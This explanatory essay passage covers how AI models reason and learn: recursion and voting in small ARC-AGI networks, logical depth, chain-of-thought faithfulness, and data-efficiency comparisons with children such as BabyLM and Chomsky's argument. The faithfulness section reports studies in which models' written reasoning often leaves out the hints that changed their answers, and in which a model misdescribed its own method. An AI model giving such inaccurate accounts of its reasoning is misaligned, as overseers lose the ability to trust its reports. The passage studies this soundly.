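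The repeated computation explains less of this success than it first seems to. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a public version of the network that scored about 40 percent. It reached 38.25 percent after the first of its four recursion steps, so the other three added about two points. Voting accounted for more of the score. The standard procedure makes 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for example by rotating the grid or changing the colours, and takes the most common answer. With a single copy, the score was 29.25 percent.

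The network also receives a label that identifies each puzzle. When the researchers replaced this label with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero, although the grids were unchanged. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the network may use the label to retrieve and apply a stored procedure for that puzzle. If so, the network relies on storage more than its small size suggests, and it is unclear how it would handle a puzzle without a label. Recursion may still have helped it learn during training.

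### Short programs that run for a long time

Computer science has separate measures for the length of a program and the time it takes to run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed computer and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure he called logical depth. In one common version, it is the shortest running time $T(p)$ among programs that are at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest:

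$$D_s(x) = \min\{T(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\}$$

A string of a million random bits has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million, because the shortest program that prints it has to contain it. Printing is quick, so the string is shallow. The first million binary digits of π look just as random, but a simple program of a few thousand bits can compute them in roughly a trillion steps. The digits of π are therefore much less complex than the random string by Kolmogorov's measure, but deeper by Bennett's.

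π is still only moderately deep, because cleverer programs are much faster without being much longer. A list showing which of a million chess positions White can win with perfect play would probably be far deeper. The rules of chess fit in a short program, but no known short program could finish the list in a reasonable time.

The distinction is useful for thinking about models. A parameter count is a little like the length of a program, and thinking time is like its running time, so a small model can compute for longer than a large one. The comparison is loose. No general method can calculate complexity or depth, and any single short answer is both simple and shallow, since a program can just print it. Depth is interesting only for long outputs, such as the answers to a whole class of questions.

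Neither quantity measures understanding. The random string has the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity for its length but contains nothing to understand. A number scrambled a trillion times by a fixed rule could take a very long time to compute without containing any further insight.

Understanding often makes a computation shorter. In one AIME problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which Bob can always win if Alice goes first. A program could work through all 2,024 sizes, each depending on earlier ones. The s1 model worked out the first few and found a pattern in which Bob wins when dividing the size by 5 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. Counting those sizes takes little more work and gives 404 + 405 = 809.

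### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model's chain of thought is not always an accurate record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned it at a rate often below 20 percent. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such inaccuracies with ordinary prompts too, though reasoning models did better than others.

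A model's answer is sometimes determined before it starts writing. Zhu and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Thinking whether pairs of questions from Quora meant the same thing. A simple classifier could predict the final answer almost perfectly from the model's internal state, so the extra computation used for written reasoning hardly affected the outcome.

Written steps do matter in other cases. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the benefit of a chain of thought did not seem to come from the added computation alone. Models varied greatly from task to task in how much they relied on these steps, and larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

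Jia and Mu (2026) connect this variation to difficulty in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time. The figure was 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

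The errors in GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other tests were mostly false statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore also tried false statements on GSM8K and changed numbers on the harder arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The false statements misled the model 6.5 percent of the time, and the changed numbers misled it 64.5 percent of the time. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. But false statements misled the model at most 24.2 percent of the time on that harder arithmetic, so the kind of error seems to matter a good deal there.

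The theory of written steps suggests that how much a model relies on its written reasoning should depend on the problem's difficulty. If a model can solve a problem in one or a few passes, it can work out the answer again without using the text. When the problem needs more dependent steps than that, the text has to hold the intermediate results, and an error in it carries over to the answer. Consistent with this, earlier work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

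Even text that a model relies on can be an incomplete account of its reasoning. It contains the results carried from one forward pass to the next, but not the computation within each pass. For example, Claude added 36 and 59 within a single pass, and its written explanation of the method was wrong.

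## How much language people need by comparison

Most of the experiments with extra computation started with a model already trained on trillions of tokens. Children learn to talk, and to reason about what people tell them, from far less language. Some people take this as a sign that models do not understand. They argue that someone who grasps how a subject works needs only a few examples, because they can work out the other cases themselves. By this argument, a learner that needs a hundred thousand times as many is probably collecting cases without grasping what they have in common.

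### Words heard and tokens read

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so estimates vary. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million by age three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) assumes 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12.

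Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, between 65,000 and 230,000 times the number of words a 12-year-old has heard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, between 390,000 and 1.4 million times the child's total. Counting the training data in words would lower these ratios somewhat, since a word often takes more than one token. The computer scientist Andrew Ng calculates in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* that a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would read about 130 million words a year. At that speed, reading Olmo's corpus would take about 42,000 years.

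These ratios compare different achievements, though. The models also learned programming, law and medicine from their corpora, and no 12-year-old knows all of that.

### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, the designer of the ARC-AGI tests, built a definition of intelligence around the amount of experience a learner needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience and how difficult it is to generalize from that experience. Schematically, each task contributes

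$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by priors and experience because a developer could otherwise give a system any level of skill by writing the solutions into the program or supplying unlimited examples. If two systems reach the same skill from the same priors, the one that needed more experience gets less credit, so a larger corpus lowers the credit for the same performance. The penalty is smaller than the ratio of word counts because Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner.

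He also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In one of his examples, the training procedure for a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a "skill program". By analogy, using trillions of tokens lowers the score of the pretraining method, and that score does not describe what the finished model does when it answers a question.

Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a useful guide for research and accepts that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

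### Models trained on a child's share of text

A fairer comparison gives a model about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a competition to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organizers supply a corpus that includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles, but entrants may use other text. Since 2025, the rules have also limited training to roughly ten passes through the text.

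BLiMP, one of the main tests, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 round, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent.

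*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The grammar in this test evidently doesn't take trillions of words to learn. The small models did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 reached by a version of GPT-BERT that the organizers had trained for comparison.

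*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the 10-million-word track of the latest round, as they stood on the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026. The table shows the range of scores for ten of the highest-scoring models on three of the nine measures.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 67–73% | 50% |
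| Entity Tracking | Identify what a box contains after several moves | 17–29% | about 20% |
| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 36–41% | 37.5% |

The BLiMP scores are lower than GPT-BERT's 81 percent, perhaps because the 2024 round did not limit the number of passes over the training data. The other two rows are more informative. After 10 million words, the models have learned a fair amount of grammar but hardly anything about how objects behave. *Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar split in models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard from 6 to 36 months of age. Their grammar improved reasonably well with more data, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text.

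The top model on that leaderboard, with an average of 42.25, came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that planned and ran the research itself. The best model from another team scored 41.80. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) beat its baseline by 11 points in a new track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese, partly by having a large language model summarize and translate the training text. The small model was trained on few words, but the large model that prepared them had been trained on far more text than any child's parents could read or hear.

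### Computation in place of data

Developers have a practical reason to make models learn from less text, since the available computation is growing much faster than the supply of writing. The obvious approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit falls quickly.

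Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a language model could perform if its developer had only 200 million tokens but unlimited computation. With standard settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the models worse on new text. The researchers solved this problem by making weight decay, the pressure towards small parameters that also mattered in the grokking experiments, up to 30 times stronger than usual. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these methods.

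In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100 million tokens, with as many as 960 passes through the data. They saved a copy of the model every two passes and trained later copies partly to match the predictions of the copy before. A weighted combination of the copies matched the loss that an ordinary method would reach with about 12.9 times as much data. On three tests of science questions and physical common sense, the ordinary method would need about 16 times as much data to match the combination.

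If the 12.9-fold saving carried over to Olmo 3, which nobody has shown, the model would still need about 430 billion tokens, some 5,000 times the highest estimate for a 12-year-old. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, also call hundreds of passes over the same data developmentally implausible. However, they add that by some estimates BabyLM entries probably use no more computation than a child's brain does. Part of a child's advantage may therefore come from doing more processing for each word heard.

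### The dispute with Chomsky

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children could not learn grammar from examples alone. What they hear is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children in the same community settle on the same one. Chomsky concluded that they are born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. Language models apparently lack these constraints, and some researchers argue that the models' fluency refutes him.

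Yes/no questions are a standard test case. To turn "the boy who is tired can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had heard only short sentences might instead move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "is the boy who tired can swim?" Children rarely make this mistake. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on 8.5 million words of speech to children, near the low end of what a three-year-old has heard, and the questions they favored fit a rule based on word order better than one based on clause structure.

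Bazin and colleagues found the same weakness in a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words. It scored 65 percent on a benchmark of the constructions in Chomsky's argument, where guessing would score 50, and it barely beat chance at forming questions. Increasing the training data to 50 million words did not help with questions. They conclude that BabyLM has not refuted Chomsky, because consistently good grammar still requires more data than people get. They add that it has not vindicated him either, since a different kind of learner might succeed without built-in grammar.

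A model trained on trillions of words can form such questions easily, but this shows only that text contains enough information to learn the rule eventually. Chomsky's claim was about learning it from what a child hears. Bazin and colleagues also doubt that the small models resemble children. A model trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, which is not the kind of language children learn to talk from, scored the same on BLiMP as one trained on the same amount of speech to and by children.

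The dispute is about how people acquire grammar, so it doesn't settle whether a model trained on more data understands what it reads. A person could accept Universal Grammar and still think a machine had reached a similar understanding in a different way.

### What the word count leaves out

Children see and touch the things that people talk about. Ng argues that training on vastly more text than any person could read partly makes up for a model's lack of these experiences. If so, a model needs more words because it has nothing else to learn from, and a word count understates how much information a child has learned from.

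Results from BabyLM have not yet confirmed that other senses reduce the need for text. Entrants have been allowed to train models on captioned images, but Choshen and colleagues report that no such entry has beaten the organizers' baselines. This is weak evidence against the idea, because seeing a still photograph with a caption differs greatly from picking up a cup and dropping it. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the image data they supplied limited the entrants' results.

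Evolution gives children a head start as well. Chollet lists four things that people seem to be born knowing about: objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and the geometry of space. But he doubts that evolution passes on large amounts of knowledge, because natural selection can encode only what affects survival and stays the same for a very long time. The size of the genome supports his view. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs hold at most about 750 megabytes, roughly an eightieth the size of Olmo 3 32B's parameters. That is too little for evolution to have supplied the equivalent of the missing trillions of words as stored facts.

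Evolution could have supplied a better way of learning, which takes much less space to specify than inborn knowledge. Chollet gives less credit for a skill that relies on inborn knowledge, but he treats an inborn learning strategy as part of the intelligence he wants to measure. If children need less language because evolution gave them a better learning method, that method counts in their favour on his measure.

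A finished language model can also learn quickly. It can often do an unfamiliar task correctly after seeing a few examples in a prompt, without any change to its parameters. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of new games in fewer actions than the median person. If training corresponds to both evolution and childhood, the fair comparison is between how an adult and a finished model handle something new.

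Models also need a lot of data to develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues could not get BabyLM models to do this reliably. They cite evidence that the attention heads responsible develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 30 to 60 times the highest estimate of how much language a 12-year-old has encountered. Chollet would also count what the model learned in training among its priors, although these priors help relatively little in the new games.

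### Prediction as training and prediction as thought

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the contrast between people who think and models that merely predict. He distinguishes the process that shapes a mind from how that mind works. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving an equation is not thinking about having children. AI companies play a role similar to evolution's when they choose a model's design and training methods.

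According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns during a person's lifetime by predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting itself when it is wrong. Alexander considers this closely analogous to next-token training. A child might learn addition partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once the child has learned it, they just add. Alexander argues that a model can also learn ordinary methods for doing sums, even though its training rewards good predictions.

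His main example is a task that really is prediction, deciding where to break a line in fixed-width text. Anthropic researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares this with the line's length by a kind of rotation. Nothing in this procedure resembles looking up how often a line break follows a certain word.

The argument depends less on predictive coding than it seems to, because the example of evolution already shows that what a process selects for can differ from what it produces. Alexander grants that people and models may still differ in important ways.

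Predictive coding changes the comparison of data. If a child learns by predicting everything it sees, hears and feels, its training data includes every waking moment, and the 84 million words are only a small part of that data.

### Slow learning and the understanding it leads to

The number of examples a learner uses does not determine what it learns from them. A pupil who needs a year to learn long division may end up understanding it as well as one who needed a week. The small network that learned clock addition needed far more practice than any child would, but it still learned a general method.

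Slow learning is still a reason for suspicion when the training data may have contained the test questions, but much less so when researchers test the model on new problems or trace its computation.

There is a better argument for connecting speed with understanding, which is that understanding normally makes further learning easier. Frank found this pattern in parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the fitted model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age $t$ as

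$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

If every hour of speech contributed equally, $\kappa$ would be 1, but the estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With $\kappa = 10.6$, a child with a 1 percent chance of saying a word at 16 months has about a 43 percent chance at 24 months. If $\kappa$ were 1, the chance at 24 months would be 1.5 percent. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from a single trip to the zoo.

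When Frank trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding exponent stayed around 1, meaning that what the models had already learned did not speed up their learning of other words. Frank suggests that children use the words and grammar they know to work out new ones, but their memory and processing speed also improve as they grow, and the data cannot separate these causes. The measurements also differ, since parents report what a child says, while the models are scored on how well they predict a word.

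This is evidence that small models lack something that lets children use what they know to learn more. It is weaker evidence about a large trained model, which may learn slowly when training changes its parameters but quickly from a prompt. To find out whether such a model's knowledge helps it learn, researchers could explain an invented branch of biology to it and count the examples it needs, then repeat the test with a model that knows less real biology.
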